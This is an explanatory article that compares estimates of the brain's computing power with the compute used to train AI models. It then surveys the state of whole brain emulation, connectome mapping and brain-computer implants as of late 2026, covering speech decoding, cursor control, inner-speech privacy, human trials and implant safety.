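The computing used to train the model could run one copy of the finished model for about 190,000 years of writing. A data center with 40,000 Rubin chips could do that much computing in a day at its top speed, though real training runs don't reach that speed.

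### A lifetime of computing

A brain's lifetime total gives another way to judge these numbers. A billion seconds is about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would do the equivalent of

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

by that age, about as much as a single Rubin chip could do in 22 months.

The AI company Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, and many with much less, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan (2026) gave the figure on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to a proposal that companies pace AI development partly by how well their models predict text, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success,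 according to a clarification cited by the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

What 10²⁶ operations amount to in human terms depends on the estimate of the brain:

| Brain's computing power (FLOP/s) | Total over 10⁹ seconds (FLOPs) | Lifetimes in 10²⁶ FLOPs |
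|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0001 |

At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, Anthropic trained these models with up to a hundred lifetimes of a brain's computing. At 10¹⁷, it used no more than one lifetime's worth. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about 10²¹, it used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that a brain does by age 32.

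The comparison leaves out an advantage on each side. A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and the lifetime total doesn't include the computation that took. A language model starts with random weights but learns from text that records what people have already discovered. The model also needs far more words than a person does. Someone who heard three words every second for a billion seconds, without sleeping, would hear three billion words, while NVIDIA's example uses 100 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times more. People must therefore learn more from each word, or learn much of what they know without words.

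### What AI achieves with this hardware

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that computers now have enough computing power for difficult intellectual work. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his weekly AI newsletter, *AI #196* (2026), that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

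Models still do worse at some things that many people do well. In the same issue, Mowshowitz called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, he judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. These are one commentator's opinions, but the contrast with mathematics makes sense, because a computer can check a proof and reward a model for getting it right, and there is no equally reliable test for good prose.

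These results are better evidence of how much computing the tasks need than of how much the brain does. If a program needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s to do something, the brain might still use 10¹⁷ for it, just as it uses 20 watts for an hour to sort a list that a computer could sort with far less energy. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also does not show that 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to find one, because companies can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a long search may use far more computing than a single conversation.

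The AI results are therefore encouraging for Carlsmith's range but don't favor either end. They count more heavily against the idea that human-level work requires 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP/s, because the models were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, which a brain that fast would perform in at most 12 days. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that these models still can't do everything a person can, and their forecast allows for AI that needs 10,000 times less computing power than the brain.

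Where models do fall short, the cause may well be the software. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which predicted text almost equally well before their later training. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without first making it better at predicting text.

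## Could a computer reproduce a particular human brain?

One proposed way to merge with machines is to become software through uploading, also called whole brain emulation. Technicians would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. This is harder than matching the brain's performance, because a copy of a particular lawyer, for example, would need even the memories, habits and skills that her job doesn't require.

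In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish a model that behaves like a typical human from one that resembles a particular person's brain more than it resembles any other brain. In the strictest version, the model would pass a personalized Turing test, meaning that people who know the person couldn't tell whether the answers came from the original or the copy. They set aside the separate question of whether the copy would be the same person.

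A program trained on the lawyer's letters might pass such a test for a while. But like the language model trained on a diary, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would lack the internal causes that made her write what she wrote.

In principle, engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a complete list of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part affects its neighbors. If the list and the rules are right, the emulation should behave like the brain. But someone would still have to decide which parts to include.

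### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the resources needed to run a human brain in real time at 11 levels of detail. They gave no figure for computing power at levels 1 and 2, which model only large functional units, or at level 11, which adds quantum effects.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
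| 4 | Spikes of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Also the location of complexes within the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
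| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Later writers quote different upper limits for this range. Zanichelli and colleagues give it as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which stops at level 9. The original table goes up to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

The level 4 figure of 10¹⁸ seems to contain an error, because its inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10¹⁹. Both numbers are above Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because this model updates every connection every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives.

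One rack of Rubin chips does about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so computing power is no longer an obstacle at level 4. Level 5 would take three or four data centers the size of Colossus 2, and level 6 more than 3,000 of them.

The roadmap also forecast that $1 million would buy enough computing power for level 4 in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. At the estimated price of a Rubin chip, $1 million now buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second, a third of the 10¹⁸ required. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, $1 million will buy enough by about 2029.

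Nobody knows which level is enough to copy a person. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the invited experts expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6, though two thought the first ones might need level 8 or 9. One participant, John Fiala, argued that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual. He thought level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and proteins contribute. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

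Emulation at any of these levels depends on an assumption called scale separation, which means that events below a certain size affect larger-scale behavior only in ways that a simple rule can summarize. For example, a physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom. But in a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep changing the large ones, so a model has to include the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain turned out to have no such cutoff.

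Even an excellent copy would soon behave differently from the original. A network of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state can grow until they change its behavior. The realistic goal is a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the person might have done whatever the model does.

### Recording a brain at work

Researchers need recordings of a brain's activity to set values that anatomy doesn't reveal, such as how readily each neuron fires, and to check the finished model against the real brain.

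Calcium imaging covers more neurons than any other recording method. It uses a protein inside neurons that glows when calcium flows in during a spike. It has recorded about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish, which are transparent, and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or a little over 1 percent of the brain, and took only two images a second. The glow also changes too slowly to show every spike. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal.

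Brain tissue scatters light, which limits detailed imaging in mice to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimeters. Electrodes can go deeper but reach far fewer cells. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

A model of a person would therefore have to get most of its values from anatomy. Some evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. To model a whole brain this way, researchers would need similar rules for other properties, such as the mix of ion channels in each cell.

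Researchers could try to skip anatomy and train a neural network on recordings alone, but this takes a great deal of data even for a worm. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Researchers could not pool data this way to reproduce a particular person's brain, because there is only one such brain to record.

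### Mapping the wiring

To make a connectome, technicians preserve a brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, which they photograph with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain, so anyone who uploads this way has to die first. The copy could replace the living brain, but there would be no way to connect them.

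The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about 12 cents per neuron.

Mammals' neurons are also larger and harder to trace. Correcting the tracing of a single axon's nearby branches in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at outsourced wages. Researchers have imaged a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, but have fully corrected the tracings of only about 2 percent of them.

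The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of a brain. A surgeon removed it during an operation for epilepsy. It holds about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and the images take up 1,400 terabytes. In the original release, experts had corrected only 104 cells, which took more than three and a half hours each.

Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometers would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. By one estimate, all the digital storage in the world in 2025 comes to 16 zettabytes. Storage may be less of a problem than it seems, because software can compress such images up to 128 times and still allow neurons to be traced accurately. At that limit, the images would take up about 16 to 22 exabytes, and companies such as ByteDance already process half an exabyte a day.

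Even perfect electron microscope images would reveal little about which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels lie in the membrane around it.

### Running the model

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected that computing power and funding for scanning were most likely to limit large simulations. Processors have since become so fast that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of a mammal's brain more than processing speed does. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processor speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. The supercomputer El Capitan can do about 42,000 times as much arithmetic as Japan's Earth Simulator could in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

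Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single chip can supply. But the model also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the chip has only 0.288 terabytes. It therefore has to run on at least four to seven chips, which must constantly exchange spikes. Programs that update a synapse only when a spike arrives would reduce this communication, but the method doesn't suit detailed neurons, whose voltages change continuously.

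Several teams have nevertheless simulated networks as large as a human brain or one of its main parts:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 27 processors (2005) | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | Simple spiking | 4.2 million |
| Cortex model, Blue Gene (2006) | 22 million | 11 billion | Hodgkin-Huxley, six compartments | 5,942 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Simple spiking | 578 |
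| Digital Twin Brain, 14,012 graphics processors (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple spiking | 65 to 119 |

The Blue Gene model is far smaller than the others but uses much more detailed neurons. None of these models reproduces a particular person's brain, because nobody has a human connectome to copy. The cerebellum model, for example, connects neurons at random, with probabilities taken from anatomical studies. Its builders checked that cells fired at realistic rates at rest and during a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene.

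In the Digital Twin Brain, Lu and colleagues based the model's connections on brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimeters wide. They adjusted the model to match a person's functional MRI scans, which track blood flow, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model's activity also predicted fairly well how people would rate the emotional effect of pictures. But functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model can match the scans closely and still get every individual neuron wrong. The team also tuned the model on the same kind of data, which makes the match weaker evidence.

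Lu's cluster had about 224 terabytes of memory on its graphics processors, or less than five bytes for each synapse. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) addresses the separate problem of setting up a network of this size. The simulator in *CerebroSim* (2026) runs on China's LineShine supercomputer and handles networks on the scale of 100 trillion synapses, twice as many as Lu's model and about the lowest estimate for a human brain. The paper also cites a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million neurons, modeled more realistically, and 26 billion synapses.

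The Blue Brain Project tried to make up for missing data with biological detail. Its model of part of a rat's cortex has 4.2 million neurons, each divided into compartments with their own ion channels. The researchers had no wiring map, so they placed synapses where the branches of different cells came close together, then removed enough to match the density in real tissue. The model reproduced some experimental results, including the cortex's response when something moves a rat's whiskers. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain built this way is realistic only in a statistical sense. That may be enough to study how a typical cortex works, but a person's memories presumably depend on their particular connections.

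A copied brain would also need a body and surroundings, real or simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, much less than simulating the brain itself. A copy in a generic body might have to relearn how to walk, because people's movements are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, and it might not feel like itself, because hormones affect mood.

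### What worms and flies show

For the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, researchers have both a connectome and more than enough computing power. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Yet BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced worm models, includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Its builders matched five of the cells to electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the rest from similar cells. They didn't know how strong the synapses were, so they adjusted the strengths until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model worm has a simulated body and zigzags toward a chemical that attracts it, but unlike a real worm, it doesn't learn which smells go with food and which with harm.

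Part of the difficulty is that some signals don't follow the worm's wiring map. Randi and colleagues tested 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that many of the fast responses depended on chemicals released outside the synapses, probably neuropeptides. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

Two worms of the same age can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, and the 1986 map combined parts of several animals. Nobody knows how many of these differences affect behavior. If they matter, a standard map won't be enough to copy an individual.

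Research on the fruit fly is more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues used a connectome to model nearly the whole brain, with more than 127,000 simple neurons and 50 million synapses. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses in the map, and predicted from images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They had only one number left to adjust, the effect of a single synapse, and set it using a known feeding reflex. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

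So a wiring map can reveal a lot about how a brain works, even when the model's neurons are very simple. But the model fly's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and the model has no electrical synapses and doesn't learn. The tests also concerned behavior that all flies share, while even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. A good first test of uploading would be to record which way a fly tends to turn, scan its brain and see whether the resulting model turns the same way.

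Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, argued that researchers should emulate insects first, partly because success would make work on mammals easier to fund. Collins thought a realistic virtual insect was achievable within 20 years, or by about 2038. Even if that forecast comes true, researchers would have only about seven years to get from an insect to a person by 2045.

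### How much AI could speed up the work

The best argument for a shorter timetable is that AI is taking over the slowest part of mapping. In 2018, people took about 11 hours to trace a fly neuron. By 2021, software did most of the tracing and people needed only 19 minutes per neuron to correct it. A newer system called PATHFINDER proposes many ways to join the fragments of a neuron and uses a second model to judge which result has a plausible shape. Its developers report that it lets a person correct 84 times as many neurons in a given time. Every correction also becomes training data for the next system, so progress could keep accelerating.

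At three and a half hours per neuron, correcting the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years of full-time work. An 84-fold improvement would reduce that to 1.8 million. AI would have to become another thousand times better to bring it down to 1,800, which a large organization could manage.

AI can't trace what the images don't show, but other kinds of microscopy may reveal more. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes smaller details visible under a light microscope. They can also label particular proteins, which is hard to do with electron microscopy. The research organization E11 Bio used this method on mouse brains whose neurons each carried a different combination of 18 added proteins. Software used these combinations as barcodes to match disconnected pieces of the same cell, which made automatic tracing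 eight times as accurate. The neurons have to make the proteins while the animal is alive, so E11 Bio used viruses to deliver the genes for them. A person who wanted a barcoded brain would need the same treatment before death.

Scanning is harder to speed up with software. At current speeds, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. To finish by 2045, they would have to start by 2035. One of the largest projects now under way is using two microscopes to image 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain over five years.

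## How much can implants read from the brain?

A scan detailed enough to copy a brain destroys it, so anyone who wants to merge with a computer while alive needs a brain-computer interface, a device that exchanges signals with working brain tissue. The best ones now let people who can barely speak or move write whole sentences and operate a computer. These devices rely on a few hundred electrodes in the brain areas that control movement, and nobody has yet used one to read a person's thoughts in general.

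### What electrodes detect

A spike slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around the neuron, and the change fades quickly with distance. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimeter can pick out the spikes of a single neuron, while one farther away detects only the combined activity of many.

Penetrating electrodes get close enough to neurons to detect single spikes. Researchers mostly use the Utah array, a small silicon chip with rows of needles 1.5 millimeters long. To place it, surgeons open the skull and the membrane underneath, then push the needles into the cortex.

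Surface electrodes lie on top of the cortex and can't distinguish individual neurons. But the voltage fluctuations they record at about 60 to 200 cycles per second closely follow the total firing of the neurons below, according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*. That total changes little if one neuron falls silent, so the signal should be more stable than a recording of single cells.

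The company Synchron makes an implant, the Stentrode, that doctors can place without opening the skull. They guide the mesh tube up the jugular vein and into a large vein beside the motor cortex. It has 16 electrodes, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. The electrodes record through the wall of the vein and can only go where a large enough vein runs.

Scalp electrodes need no surgery, but the skull weakens and blurs the signal. Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words* describes a recent example, in which the rows and columns of an on-screen keyboard flash in turn. About 300 milliseconds after the item the user is watching lights up, the brain produces a response that the electrodes can detect. They detect only which item the user is attending to, so a language model speeds up typing by suggesting whole words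 and phrases to choose from. With these suggestions, healthy volunteers typed up to three times as fast as with an older system.

| Position | Typical number of electrodes | What they detect | How doctors place them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp | Tens to hundreds | Blurred activity of large areas | A cap |
| Blood vessel | 16 | Combined activity near a vein | A catheter through the neck |
| Brain surface | A few to 1,024 | Total firing of the cells below | An opening in the skull |
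| Inside the cortex | 96 to 1,024 | Spikes of single cells or small groups | An opening in the skull, then needles or threads in the tissue |

### From voltages to words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of everyday implant use. The participant has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed four Utah arrays with 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech.

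When he tries to speak, the system measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, or 7.7 million times a second across all electrodes. Software then counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which suggests a nearby neuron has spiked, and measures the signal's strength in the frequency range of spikes. This produces two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds, or 25,600 numbers a second in total.

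Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate how likely he is to be attempting each of the 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of American English. Language models then search for the most likely sequence of words from a 125,000-word vocabulary. The network learned from sentences whose wording the researchers knew because he had either copied them from a screen or confirmed that the computer got them right.

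The language models fill in much of what the brain signals leave unclear, so the mistakes are real English words in an order that can sound almost sensible. One sentence the man marked as incorrect ended in "the premium waters for the anna doll."

The same four arrays let him control a computer cursor. He imagines moving his right hand, and a second decoder converts the brain activity into the cursor's direction and speed. A third decoder detects when he imagines clicking. This worked even though the arrays are in the brain's speech area, not its hand area.

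### Speech at home and in the laboratory

Over nearly two years the man used the system for more than 3,800 hours at home with no researcher present, and he kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. Without the system he managed about 7 words a minute, either through people who had learned to understand him or with a mouse he moved with his head.

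Card and colleagues report a word accuracy above 99 percent in tests where the participant read sentences from a screen and voiced them as well as he could, at 30.6 words a minute. That accuracy does not apply to the speed of 56 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, he reached 49.7 words a minute with 96.5 percent accuracy.

In daily life he rated 53.3 percent of his sentences as correct straight away. He fixed another 12.9 percent himself and called 26.1 percent mostly correct. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so at 99 percent accuracy per word, about 90 percent of the sentences should have been perfect. The 53.3 percent rate suggests the system got about 94 percent of words right, if errors were spread evenly. He judged strictly, counting a wrong plural as an error. For most of this time he used an older decoder, so the current one may do better.

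Speech decoding has become much more accurate since 2023, but no faster. That year a Stanford team reported decoding 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, with an error rate of 23.8 percent on a vocabulary of the same size, according to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*. Another early system reached about 78 words a minute, according to *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface*.

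### Cursor control in bits per second

To measure cursor control, researchers ask the user to click on one highlighted square after another in a grid of N squares:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

On a grid of 14 by 14 squares, each correct click conveys 7.6 bits. The man in Card's study averaged 2.9 bits a second with his implant, or one correct click every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, he reached only 0.8 bits a second on the same grid. But the eye tracker is still better for some tasks. On a grid of 36 larger squares, it reached 2.59 bits a second, compared with 1.67 for the implant.

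Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, gives much higher figures. In October 2026 it announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). On a 14-by-14 grid, that would be about one and a half correct clicks a second. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and several Neuralink participants have reached that range. The record is one user's best performance, so it isn't directly comparable to Card's average. Neuralink also records from the areas that control the hand and arm, which probably helps.

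Neuralink has also cut calibration time for some participants from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers moved a model from one participant to another and left 99 percent of its weights unchanged. The transferred model worked better than the second participant's existing decoder. If this holds for more people, new users could start with a decoder that already mostly works.

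Speech can also be measured in bits per second. If all 125,000 words were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, and 56 words a minute would come to 16 bits a second. Words in real sentences are far more predictable, so the true rate is lower.

### Inner speech and private thoughts

A decoder for attempted speech picks up commands to muscles. Reading the silent voice in someone's head would be closer to reading thought. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues tested this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) with four people who had Utah arrays in the motor cortex, including the man in Card's study and the woman from Stanford.

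Researchers found that imagining a word produces nearly the same pattern of brain activity as trying to say it, only weaker. Choosing among seven short words, a simple program was right 98 percent of the time when one Stanford participant tried to say a word, and 73 percent of the time when she imagined it. Guessing would have been right 14 percent of the time.

Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time.

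| Task | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| Voiced speech, Card and colleagues | 30.6 | 125,000 | Under 1% |
| Silent mouthing, Card and colleagues | 49.7 | 125,000 | 3.5% |
| Imagined speech, Kunz and colleagues | – | 50 | 14% to 33% |
| Imagined speech, Kunz and colleagues | – | 125,000 | 26% to 54% |

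These people were deliberately imagining sentences they had been given. To find out whether an implant could pick up private thoughts, Kunz and colleagues also set tasks that encourage people to talk to themselves. One participant memorized a row of three arrows, such as up, right, up. The researchers could use activity in her speech area to identify the arrows more accurately than chance. They couldn't do the same when she memorized a line drawing that called for similar hand movements, presumably because she remembered it as a picture. When two participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

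Free thought was harder to decode. When participants were asked to think of a favorite movie quote, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish.

Even so, an implant could decode some inner speech by accident, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined speech. To prevent this, Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. They also had one participant unlock the system by imagining a keyword, and the system correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75 percent of the time.

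In September 2026, the Texas company Paradromics (2026) announced that its first long-term participant also showed distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech. This supports the basic finding in another person with another device, but provides little evidence about thoughts that aren't in words.

### The human trials in late 2026

| Group | Position | People with long-term implants | Electrodes | Status in the United States |
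|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Inside the cortex | More than 30 | 1,024 in the original design | May start a pivotal trial |
| Synchron | Blood vessel | 10 with the first version, some with the second | 16 in the first version | Enrollment paused |
| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | 1 | More than 400 | Early feasibility study |
| Precision Neuroscience | Brain surface | None | 1,024 | Cleared for up to 30 days |
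| BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals | Inside the cortex | 14 by 2021, more since | 96 to 384 | Research only |

None of the four companies can yet sell an implant for long-term use in the United States. Neuralink is closest. In late November 2026 it said that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, the kind of study the agency requires before it considers letting a company sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that the company didn't state the trial's size or length. Neuralink is also testing speech decoding, and one participant has phoned his wife in a synthetic voice. The company has not published detailed figures for speed or accuracy, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął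 nią sterować* (2026).

Synchron stopped enrolling people for its second-generation device in November because of a problem with the lead, the cable that carries signals from the electrodes to the implanted electronics. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company made the decision itself and found no danger to patients. Users of the first version had sent messages and shopped online with it.

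Surgeons at the University of Michigan placed Paradromics' first long-term implant in June 2026, in a woman with a disease that affects her speech. A wire under her skin connects it to a transmitter in her chest so that, unlike with the BrainGate arrays, nothing passes through the skin. She has used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company quotes three sentences decoded without a mistake, too few to establish an error rate. Precision's surface array has FDA clearance only for temporary use, such as mapping the brain during surgery.

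### Damage, scarring and wear

BrainGate provides the best evidence on implant safety. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews its results from 2004 to 2021 for 14 people, who had their implants for an average of 872 days. Researchers counted 68 device-related problems, about half of them skin irritation where the connector passes through the scalp. Six were serious, or one for every 5.6 years that a person had an implant. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* reports that none caused death or permanent disability.

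Someone who can't speak may gladly accept such a risk, but the case is much weaker for a healthy person who can already type. At the same rate, a million people with implants would have about 180,000 serious adverse events a year. A device with no connector through the skin should cause fewer problems. Neuralink says its device has caused no serious adverse events, but its participants have had their implants for less than three years.

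Implants on the brain's surface or in a vein don't pierce brain tissue, but they have other risks. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts the risk of infection from electrodes under the brain's outer membrane at 1 to 3 percent, and the risk of bleeding that causes symptoms at up to 4 percent. The main concern with a Stentrode, which sits in a vein, is a blood clot. Scans of four people with the implant found no blocked veins after a year, during which they took drugs to prevent clots.

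Over time, scar tissue forms around penetrating electrodes and can weaken the signal. The electrodes also wear out. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years and found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips. Movement can also pull electrodes out. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reported that in 2024, several threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant within weeks of being implanted, which reduced the number of working electrodes. Engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing the software.

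Some implants have kept working for years. In Card's study, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months. The longest-used Stentrode has lasted more than five years, according to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. A Dutch woman with late-stage ALS used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped after seven and a half years because she could no longer control it reliably, although doctors and engineers found no technical fault. A permanent merger would need implants that last for decades or that surgeons can replace many times.

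### The distance to every neuron

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. The largest recordings of individual spikes in animals now cover roughly 10⁴ neurons. A human brain has 8.6 × 10¹⁰, which is 8.6 million times as many, or about 23 doublings. At 7.4 years each, they would take

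23 × 7.4 = 170 years

To record every neuron by the end of 2045, the number would have to double about every ten months.

The number of electrodes in human implants has grown slightly faster than the trend. BrainGate's first array had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first participant received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling every 5.9 years. At that pace, reaching one electrode for every neuron would take another 26 doublings, or about 155 years. This is only a rough estimate, because it is based on two devices and an electrode can pick up more than one neuron.

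Starting from the million mouse neurons recorded with calcium imaging would leave only 16 doublings, and one every 14 months would be fast enough. However, the method misses many spikes and can't image neurons deep in the brain.

Implants have to be tested in people, which takes time even if AI speeds up the engineering, as Kurzweil would argue it will. Nearly three years passed between Neuralink's first implant and permission for a pivotal trial. If the number of neurons doubled every ten months, it should have grown tenfold in that time. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled even faster, every seven months, but a data center doesn't need human trials.

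Heat and wiring are harder to overcome than slow trials. Brain tissue tolerates only a degree or two of warming, and every channel needs an amplifier, which gives off heat. If each amplifier used one microwatt, which is very little by today's standards, 86 billion of them, one for each of the brain's neurons, would use 86 kilowatts. That is more than 4,000 times the brain's own power use. To keep the total within one watt, each could use only about 12 trillionths of a watt.

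If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had its own wire, a hundredth of a millimeter thick, the wires would form a bundle about three meters across. If each electrode instead recorded from all the neurons within a tenth of a millimeter, the brain would need roughly 300 million electrodes. That is still about 300,000 times as many as Neuralink's implant has, and they would have to reach every part of the brain without destroying much of it. Proposals to record from the whole brain therefore tend to rely on tiny wireless devices.

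### How many neurons a useful link needs

The speech results strongly support the idea that a link might be useful long before it reached every neuron. The error rate fell from 23.8 percent in the Stanford study to less than 1 percent in Card's, even though both participants had 256 electrodes. They were different people, and only half of the Stanford participant's electrodes were in the speech area of the motor cortex, so better placement and better software probably account for much of the gain.

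Decoders can work with so few neurons because the activity of neurons in the same area tends to rise and fall together, so a sample shows most of what the group is doing, much as a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election. By this reasoning, a link might need a few hundred well-placed electrodes for each kind of information, and thousands or millions for the whole brain.

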